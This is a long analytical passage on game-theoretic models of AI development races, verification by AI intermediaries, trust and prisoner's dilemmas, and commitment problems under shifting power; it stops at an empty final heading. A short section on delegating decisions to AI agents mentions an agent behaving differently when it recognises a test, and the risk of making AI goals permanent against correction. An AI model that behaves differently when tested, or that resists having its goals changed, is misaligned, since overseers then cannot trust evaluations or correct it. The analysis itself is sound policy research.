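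Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in *Correspondence*. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had long argued that states can reveal peaceful aims through what they do with their weapons. In Kydd's theory of reassurance, a state makes a concession that a peaceful state would make but an aggressive one wouldn't. Glaser adds that a state can give up weapons suited to attack while keeping those it needs for defence.

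Suppose any state gains 10 from reassuring a rival. A peaceful state that scraps some missiles loses 5 in security, but an aggressive one loses 20 because it had plans for them, so only the peaceful state scraps them. But if the aggressive state could easily rebuild the missiles later, it would scrap them too. An inspector who could confirm that the missiles were gone and watch for new ones would therefore provide evidence about intentions. This differs from the sunk costs in Patell and Guest's model, where both kinds of state gave up the same amount and the aggressive one had more to gain.

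Optimists also argue that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one, a view that *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's later book, describes and rejects. Suppose a rival initially thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, then sees five clues, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state. If the clues are independent, the odds that the state is peaceful rise to 32 to 1, and the chance that it is aggressive falls to 3 percent. But if an aggressive state would stage all five as part of one plan, they count as a single clue, and the chance of aggression falls only to 33 percent. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about whether such clues are independent, which is hard to establish.

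The two sides also disagree about the end of the Cold War. Kydd sees Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet missiles and troops as reassurance that worked. Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that the United States and the Soviet Union remained acutely uncertain about each other between 1985 and 1990 and went on competing.

Both could be partly right, because a rival can stay uncertain and still see too little danger to justify an attack. In the earlier example, the rival would hold off if it put the chance of aggression at 25 percent or less. That threshold falls sharply as the possible loss grows. If an aggressive state could inflict a loss of 1,000 instead of 40, and the rival would still lose 10 in a preventive conflict, the rival would attack whenever it put the chance of aggression above 1 percent. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most damaging when one side could end the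 other's independence, which is the case that most worries Patell and Guest.

An intermediary also can't make governments agree on which evidence matters. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers treat as credible, so a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies may interpret the same rival's behaviour differently. Both might accept a verdict that the rival had destroyed its missiles and still disagree about why.

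### Would it help to delegate decisions to AI agents?

An inspector can copy an AI agent and run it through thousands of simulated crises, which is impossible with a human leader. If governments delegated important decisions to such agents, one might hope inspectors could verify intentions directly.

An intermediary could confirm an AI agent's instructions, find the lowest offer it accepts in simulated negotiations, and test whether it ever attacks first. The tests wouldn't cover every situation, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised them as tests. But they would produce better evidence than anyone has about a foreign leader.

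But an agent's resolve may not match its owner's. Suppose two governments would each accept a share of 0.4 rather than fight, but each instructs its agent to refuse anything below 0.6. The intermediary truthfully confirms both instructions. If the governments can't overrule their agents, conflict follows because the demands add up to 1.2, more than the whole, unless the agents can adjust to each other as the conditional programs described earlier do. If the governments can overrule their agents, each will expect the other to step in and accept less, so the verified instructions reveal little about the governments' own resolve.

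Promises of restraint are hard to verify for the same reason. Leaders who want to attack could retrain the agent, replace it or order other forces to act. They could also feed the agent false evidence that the rival had attacked first. An inspector who examined only the agent would miss most of these possibilities.

A government could make the promise firmer by giving up its power to overrule the agent, but then it couldn't correct the agent's mistakes. Patell and Guest note that people often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as necessary for preventing accidents, and warn that a method for making those goals permanent could also preserve malicious ones.

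A compromise would let leaders overrule the agent only slowly and in public. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the document that sets out how a model should behave, along with audits whenever someone removes a guarantee. Two governments could go further and agree to give each other 30 days' notice before any change to an agent that controls weapons takes effect. An intermediary could check that the declared systems enforced the delay. Leaders could still change their minds, but they couldn't use those systems for a surprise attack unless they found a way around the delay. It would not restrain forces outside the agent's control.

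## Does knowing a rival's position make an AI race safer?

Capability is easier to inspect than intentions, so an AI intermediary might mainly report how far ahead or behind each side is. In the bargaining examples, proof of strength prevented conflict because the two sides could use it to agree on terms. But if they are going to race anyway, the same proof can change how carefully they race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival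 succeeds gets 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could choose slightly less than 0.3 and win. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and the two would keep cutting until the leader's safety was down to 0.2. At that point the laggard would have to drop every precaution just to draw level, so the leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

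If capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33 percent if each knows only its own
- 42 percent if both know both

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so the winner is usually reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often. But public knowledge isn't always more dangerous than private knowledge. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50 percent when teams know neither capability, 78 percent when each knows only its own, and 67 percent when both are public.

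The danger of openness in this model depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. If two teams know they are almost level, either can then win the whole prize by cutting safety very slightly.

### When a small lead might not be enough

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this model but added luck. A state's net performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level. The chance that A beats B is now

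e^(m × k_A) ÷ (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B))

where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If A's net performance is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, A wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when it is 10, and more than 99 percent when it is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'.

If s is each side's safety level, A's expected payoff is

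s_A × (chance A wins) + (1 − enmity) × s_B × (chance B wins)

When two sides know they are equally capable and have an enmity of 1, either can raise its chance of winning by cutting its safety level, s. A tiny cut raises that chance by m ÷ 4 times the cut, where m is decisiveness. Each win is worth s, so the side gains s × m ÷ 4 times the cut. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, so it loses 1 ÷ 2 times the cut. The gain and loss balance when s = 2 ÷ m. Both sides are therefore completely safe when decisiveness is 2 or less, but choose a safety level of only 0.2 when it is 10.

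Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases and find that the race is always at least as safe when no state knows any capability, including its own, as when each state knows only its own. In the first case, neither state can tell whether it is ahead or behind, so neither knows whether cutting corners would help. When each state knows only its own capability, more capable states choose more safety. When both capabilities are public, the states' choices depend on the gap between them.

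Public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the plotted example, with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it becomes riskier when decisiveness rises above about 6. The extra risk doesn't keep growing as decisiveness increases, though. With the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race with no luck give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is private or public.

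### What rivals do when they learn the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut back on safety to try to win. Both effects appear in a smaller version of their model with invented numbers. Suppose each side is equally likely to be weak, with a capability of 0, or strong, with a capability of 0.8, and enmity is 1. The table gives the chance of disaster.

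| | Decisiveness 10, each knows only its own strength | Decisiveness 10, both strengths public | Decisiveness 2, each knows only its own strength | Decisiveness 2, both strengths public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 44% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Both weak | 80% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| One strong, one weak | 44% | 35% | 3% | 9% |
| Average | 53% | 58% | 5% | 4% |

At a decisiveness of 10, a strong side raises its safety level from 0.56 to 0.73 if it learns that its rival is weak, but lowers it to 0.2 if it learns that its rival is also strong. The harm from the second change outweighs the benefit of the first.

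At a decisiveness of 2, openness helps for a different reason. A weak side that can't see its rival takes some risks in case it is behind, and stops when it learns the rival is weak too. But openness does some harm in unequal pairs, because the weak side then knows it is behind and cuts its safety further.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of fear of being behind. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can explain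 only part of the build-up.

The space race is their example of a race known to be close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project. A launch attempt failed in December, and an American satellite reached orbit the next month. These cases fit the model loosely at best, since missile counts and launch speed don't measure safety.

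The atomic bomb is closer to what the model describes, because some of its builders feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government became confident that money would produce a bomb, spent heavily, and went ahead with the first test despite the remaining worries. A race can therefore become more decisive as it goes on, and information may become dangerous near the end even if it was harmless at the start.

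### A helpful AI that can't stay silent

Disclosure can hurt even the side it is meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker doesn't know which, and chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

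| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender gets 2 either way.

Now add an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for the defender at that moment. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. If the AI stays silent, the attacker can therefore infer that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

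This is the unraveling described earlier, except that the attacker's response to bad news is now disastrous. The AI makes no mistakes and wants only to help, yet the defender would have been better off if the AI had committed, before learning anything, never to speak. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that information can leave someone worse off in strategic situations, and Mattsson and colleagues show that this can happen even when the AI tells only the defender. In another of their games, a private tip lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2 because the attacker expects the tip and changes its plans.

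These results prove that such games exist but don't establish how common they are. In a different game, Mattsson and colleagues find that an AI can help the defender by revealing some facts and concealing others. For AI developers, the worrying case is a rival that would attack or sabotage a lagging developer if it were certain that the developer was weak.

### How close are the rivals now?

The leading American developers have similarly capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap, which is within the margin of error, represents less than two months of progress.

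The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. But Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent. Both measures could be right, since a small difference in test scores may take months to close. But a government told that the gap was 2.7 percent would probably think the race was much closer than one told that it was eight months.

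One release can also abruptly change how large a lead appears. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American leaders took comfort in a lead of six to 12 months until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest frontier models in cyber tests. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that the gap might grow to nine months.

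Public releases may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often keep their best models internal at first. It also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't learn from American models and methods. This estimate may better indicate who could win a race, because copying helps a laggard keep up but not overtake. It also conflicts with both race models' assumption that each side's capability is fixed and independent of its rival's.

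Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Decisiveness would be high if the first developer to reach some threshold could then pull away from everyone else, and low if rivals could always catch up a few months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with confidence about how effort turns into results, and the steady rise in Epoch AI's index is some reason for that confidence. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the lead on that index from each other, and neither lead has settled the race.

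What leaders believe about a lead may matter as much as its size. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Someone who thinks this way will see even a fairly wide gap as a reason to hurry.

The two models also assume that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension, in which the loser's safety level also matters, is more realistic because several AI developers run powerful systems at once. In that extension, risk rises in all three information cases, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

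### When should a verifier report the gap?

If the race will continue regardless, the case for reporting the gap between rivals is strongest when one side wrongly believes it is behind, as the United States did in 1957, and when a small lead would decide little. The intermediary should withhold the gap when the rivals are close and think the next small advance could decide everything. It may have little to withhold about the leading American companies, since public tests already show how close they are.

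The intermediary can't just report when the news is calming, though. In the example with strong and weak sides, suppose it reports only when the two are unequal. Each side knows its own strength, so it can infer from silence that its rival is equally strong or equally weak. At a decisiveness of 10, the average risk is 58 percent, the same as if the intermediary had reported everything. The parties would have to either decide before the inspection whether the intermediary will report positions at all, or have it stay silent at random in some of the unequal cases too.

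The governments should also agree beforehand on how to compare their AI systems. A ranking based on one kind of coding would be more likely to cause a false alarm than a comparison that includes unreleased models and covers the abilities each government fears.

The answer can change if a deal is possible. Suppose two strong sides face a race with a decisiveness of 10, and a safe joint arrangement would be worth 1 in total. If each knows only its own strength, it expects 0.42 from racing, so a deal has to give each side at least that much. Once both learn that they are equal, each expects only 0.1, because the race would be so dangerous, and the bargaining range grows from 0.16 to 0.8. Learning that the race is close would make an unrestrained race deadlier, but it also gives both sides much more reason to call the race off, provided that each can check that the other has stopped. An intermediary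 should therefore be more willing to report a close race to rivals who are negotiating than to rivals who aren't.

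## When does checking a rival's conduct make restraint rational?

Two rivals can call off a race only if each believes the other is really stopping, because a side that stops while its rival secretly continues may lose everything. How much an inspection can help depends on what each side would do if it were certain the other had stopped.

### Two games

Suppose each of two governments can either restrain its AI development or race. The table gives one government's payoffs in two games, using invented numbers. The other government's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

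| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a government that is sure its rival will show restraint does best to show restraint too. If q is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore rational if q is at least two thirds. Governments need less trust if a race would be worse for everyone. If mutual racing were worth 1 instead of 2, a chance of one half would be enough.

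In this game, an AI intermediary can help just by providing information. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be restraining or racing. The intermediary always clears a restrained rival, but it also wrongly clears half of the rivals that are racing. After a clearance, the chance that the rival is restraining is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. Even with this error rate, a clearance gives the government just enough assurance to restrain itself. But the rival needs similar evidence about the first government, because it will race if it still has doubts.

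In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3q and restraint is worth 4q, where q is the probability that the rival shows restraint. Racing is therefore better for every value of q. Even a government certain that its rival had stopped would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Monitoring can help only if the rival responds to what it learns, so that if a government secretly starts racing, its rival soon races too.

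### Which game is a race to superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about survival. They argue that, on those premises, even a state that raced alone would risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy, so it should prefer mutual restraint.

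In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing is worth 1. Their table seems to swap the other two payoffs, which should be 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone to match their description. With those values, a government should restrain if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect monitors to spot a superintelligence project easily because it would need enormous data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

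Some heads of AI companies have described similar preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man committed himself to anything by saying this, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either would do.

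Racing alone may also be more attractive than Katzke and Futerman suppose. A government without a competitor could spend more time on safety, and its leaders might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger. A rival might still attack, but only if it discovered that the government was racing. If racing alone looked better than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

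Restraining alone is the worst outcome for a side in both games, so a common objection to a moratorium is an argument against stopping alone, not against a mutual agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warns that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

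Roussel and colleagues' own model, in a preprint that hasn't been through peer review, makes the game depend on how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligence. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and they measure the harm against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

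- If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, each state races whatever the other does.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, the states face a trust dilemma.
- If it is greater still, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser of a safe race still got 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. A government that thought the harm equaled the benefit would then face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. These thresholds depend on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium look limited at present, but expect them to improve as concern about AI grows.

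The two papers also differ about what restraint achieves. In Katzke and Futerman's paper, the states remain independent if both restrain themselves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes superintelligence safe but one state still wins it, so two equal rivals that both pause each have only an even chance of winning. Each side therefore has a stronger reason to cheat on a moratorium that only postpones the contest than on one that both expect to last.

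### How likely must detection be?

A government that can't tell whether its rival would like to race alone can plan for the prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival would. Monitoring that deters that kind of rival should also reassure one that wouldn't, although it may have to be more intrusive than reassurance would require.

The required chance of detection is the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from detected cheating. In the earlier inspection example, it was two thirds because a cheat stood to gain twice as much as it could lose. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing in secret gains 1, because the cheat gets 5 instead of 4. If the rival finds out and races too, the cheat gets 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. A one in three chance of detection is therefore enough.

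The loss comes from the rival's response, so even certain detection wouldn't deter anyone if the rival would do nothing. The threat to resume racing is credible here because the rival would get 2 by racing and 0 by continuing to restrain itself.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development. In his example, a country gets 3.2 from a successful secret breakout, 2.5 from cooperation, 1 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival races. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, because that is how much better cooperation is than an open race. Gan assumes that cheating is detected early enough for the other country to respond, which gets harder as computing power grows during the pause.

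A government might reasonably want better odds than this. If a rival cheated anyway, because it misjudged the risk or valued victory more than expected, it would have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would require a 90 percent chance of detection. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even with good monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

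### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, each of which develops AI until it decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's own profits, lowers its rival's, and risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits forever. The risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both firms stop.

While the risk is low, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if its rival does too. The same race can therefore resemble a prisoner's dilemma at first and become a trust dilemma later.

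If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the disaster can still happen during the delay.

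Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, read as annual rates, show how much delay matters. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent. It also brings a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. In units of a year's current profit, a firm expects:

- 10 if both stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes
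- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices
- 4.7 if it stops and its rival takes a year to notice, on average, and then stops too

Stopping first is better than racing forever if the average delay is 15 years or less. With longer delays, both firms racing until disaster is a stable outcome, but so is both stopping. The limit is this high because racing is almost suicidal in the example and each firm knows that the other is rational.

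### Why faster monitoring can backfire

Now suppose the rival might be a committed racer, one that will never stop whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. With the same rates and an average delay of two years, trust falls into three zones.

If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9 percent, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the two stable outcomes are that rational firms both stop at once or that they race forever. Above 17 percent, two rational firms could still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this falls quickly as the rival becomes more likely to be rational, to about 4 percent when the rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational.

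Faster monitoring makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner. It also reduces what a firm loses by continuing to race until the other firm has visibly stopped. The table shows a firm's expected payoff from each plan when the chance that its rival is rational is about 8 percent.

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Stop now, when a rational rival would also stop now | Race until the rival has visibly stopped, when a rational rival would stop now | Stop first, when a rational rival would wait for news | Race forever, when the rival does too |
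|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes three years to confirm that a rival has stopped, two rational firms that both plan to stop now will do so, because waiting for confirmation would be slightly worse. With a one-year delay, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, so both race to disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing forever. Firms no longer follow through on a shared plan to stop now when the average delay falls below about 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below about seven months.

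The recovery is weak at such low trust. In the model, the chance that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 90 percent with a six-month delay, and instant news lowers this ceiling only to 30 percent. But the trap is also narrow, because with these rates faster monitoring can eliminate early stopping only if the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Governments that trust each other more than that have little reason to fear that a faster intermediary will have this effect. Those that trust each other less would do better to introduce rapid reporting all at once than to speed it up gradually.

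### Pacing instead of stopping

Developers might also slow down without stopping. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms would slow down out of self-interest in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms pace by developing only as fast as safety research advances.

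Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 percent, while safety research advances at half the speed of full development. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety research, their profits grow by 10 percent. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids a disaster risk of more than 10 percent a year. At lower risks, both firms prefer to race, so an intermediary has no mutual restraint to protect.

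If the risk is between 10 and 20 percent a year, both pacing and racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A leading firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 percentage points of growth in its profits. Above 20 percent, pacing remains stable but constant racing doesn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

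Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would be 5 and 10 percent.

Between the thresholds, each firm can keep its rival to the agreement by pacing as long as the rival does and threatening to race forever if the rival speeds up. When both can see each other's speed immediately, neither can build a lead before the other reacts.

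### Progress inside the laboratory

Because AI developers often keep new models internal at first, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between a firm's internal progress and its deployment, and assume that its rival learns of the progress only at deployment. A firm can then race in secret during the delay. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a one-year delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead equal to six months of work at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up because both firms are moving at the maximum speed.

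Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive. If the firms in the pacing example discount profits at 30 percent a year, that delay is about six months when the disaster risk is 11 percent a year and about three years when the risk is 15 percent. At 20 percent or more, pacing can survive any delay, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger. If the risk is below 10 percent, removing the delay doesn't help.

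They suggest that an evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. An AI intermediary could do the same by reading training records every day and reporting when development exceeded the agreed pace. It would have to cover models the company used only internally, because a report on released models would come too late.

The extension treats an internal model as harmless and unprofitable until the firm deploys it. In practice, a model can help build its successor before it is deployed, which would make secret racing more rewarding than the formula assumes. It can also cause an accident inside the company, which would make secret racing more dangerous.

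### What a continuous report would have to cover

An intermediary's job depends on which paper's assumptions are closer to the truth. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so one reliable confirmation that it has stopped is enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can speed up again whenever they like, so the intermediary has to keep watching. The second assumption is more realistic for AI developers, who can restart a training programme. Being able to restart lets each firm punish cheating, but Fudenberg and Koh note that it could also prolong a race if firms used the threat of resuming to keep each other from stopping.

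The pacing model leaves out rivals who would race whatever happened, which is partly why shorter delays never do harm in the model. Negotiators who suspect they face such a rival can't rely on that result.

The papers also disagree about whether existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. If they don't, the intermediary only needs to confirm that training has stopped. If systems that are ahead of safety research do stay dangerous, it also has to report how far ahead of that research they are and whether the gap is closing. That requires a judgement about how safe the systems are, which the two sides may dispute. It could also reveal how close the rivals are to each other, which can make them less careful if the agreement collapses.

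News about existing danger may even weaken restraint. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin* where the risk continues after both firms stop, a firm stops racing if its profit growth is lower than the yearly increase in risk divided by the sum of its discount rate and the current risk. Suppose racing raises its profits by 8 percent a year and adds 2 percentage points to the annual risk, and its discount rate is 10 percent. If the current risk is 10 percent, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 10 percent, so the firm stops. If the current risk is 30 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent and the firm keeps racing, because it has less of a future to protect. An accurate report that today's systems were already very dangerous could therefore lead a rival to keep racing.

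## Can verification keep a deal alive while power is shifting?

Monitoring can sustain restraint when a government that catches its rival cheating can still respond. If the rival is growing stronger, the government may soon lose that ability, and a promise the rival makes today will then be worth little. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed how this can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything.

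### Attacking before it is too late

Suppose two sides share benefits worth 20 this year and 80 over all later years. A war would settle the division permanently but destroy 20 percent of the remaining benefits. The declining side would win 75 percent of the time if it fought now, but only 25 percent next year. Both sides know all of this.

Fighting now is worth 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60 to the declining side and 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 to the rising side. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives the declining side between 60 and 80.

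Next year, however, the rising side could get 0.75 × 0.8 × 80 = 48 by fighting, so it won't accept less. Even if it gives up the whole 20 this year, the declining side can't count on more than 80 − 48 = 32 afterwards. That total of 52 is less than the 60 the declining side expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

The rising side would promise its rival 40 of the later 80, because it would keep 40 instead of the 20 it expects from a war today. But next year it could break the promise and get 48.

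Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the sides save by not fighting. Here the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from 20 to 48, a shift of 28, while the sides save only 20 by not fighting. If the shift were smaller, and the declining side's chance of winning fell to 50 percent instead of 25, that side could get up to 68 by waiting and wouldn't attack.

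If the model goes on indefinitely and both sides are patient, the size of the shift needed to cause war depends only on how destructive war is. If war destroys 20 percent of the benefits, a one-time shift of more than 25 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to cause it. If war destroys half of the benefits or more, no shift is large enough.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two of Fearon's cases described earlier: the advantage of striking first, and concessions that make the other side stronger. A side that negotiates instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which also shifts power.

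### When the truth confirms the fear

An intermediary wouldn't help in this example. Even if it proved the odds, the costs and the rising side's sincere wish for peace, the declining side would still attack.

Verification can even cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the declining side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will make a breakthrough and grow stronger. By waiting, the declining side can get up to 84 if there is no breakthrough and up to 52 if there is one. The average is 68, so it waits. If an inspector then proves that the breakthrough is coming, the most it can expect from waiting falls to 52, which is less than it expects from attacking, so it attacks.

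Powell thinks something like this happened in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official could still doubt that Hitler planned to expand further east. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. They became more willing to fight as they learned more about his aims, and days before the war the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him. Germany may also have misjudged whether Britain would fight over Poland, so private information probably played some part. Powell replies that such a misjudgment can't easily explain Germany's all-out air offensive in the summer of 1940, when it had much less reason to doubt British resolve.

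Long civil wars are another reason to doubt that private information explains most fighting. Fearon reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He observes that after a few years of war, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination well.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) tested the two explanations separately. Participants played repeated rounds of a bargaining game in which they could settle or go to war. For some, a mechanism enforced their agreements, while others could go back on their offers. Quek also varied whether players had private information.

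The results favoured Powell's explanation. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) reports that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. The earlier work found that each of three kinds of enforcement reduced conflict. These results suggest that removing secrets may not help much if a commitment problem remains, but they don't show that private information is harmless when power is stable.

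Other experiments support more specific predictions. Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when the future mattered more, the reverse of what usually happens in repeated games. This is because the rising side has less to offer today when most of the benefits lie in the future. In the two-period example, if this year were worth 50 and all later years together another 50, the rising side could give up 50 at once, and its rival could count on up to 70 by waiting. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars, as long as the rising side's first offer was large enough.

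### Would a government attack a rival's AI project?

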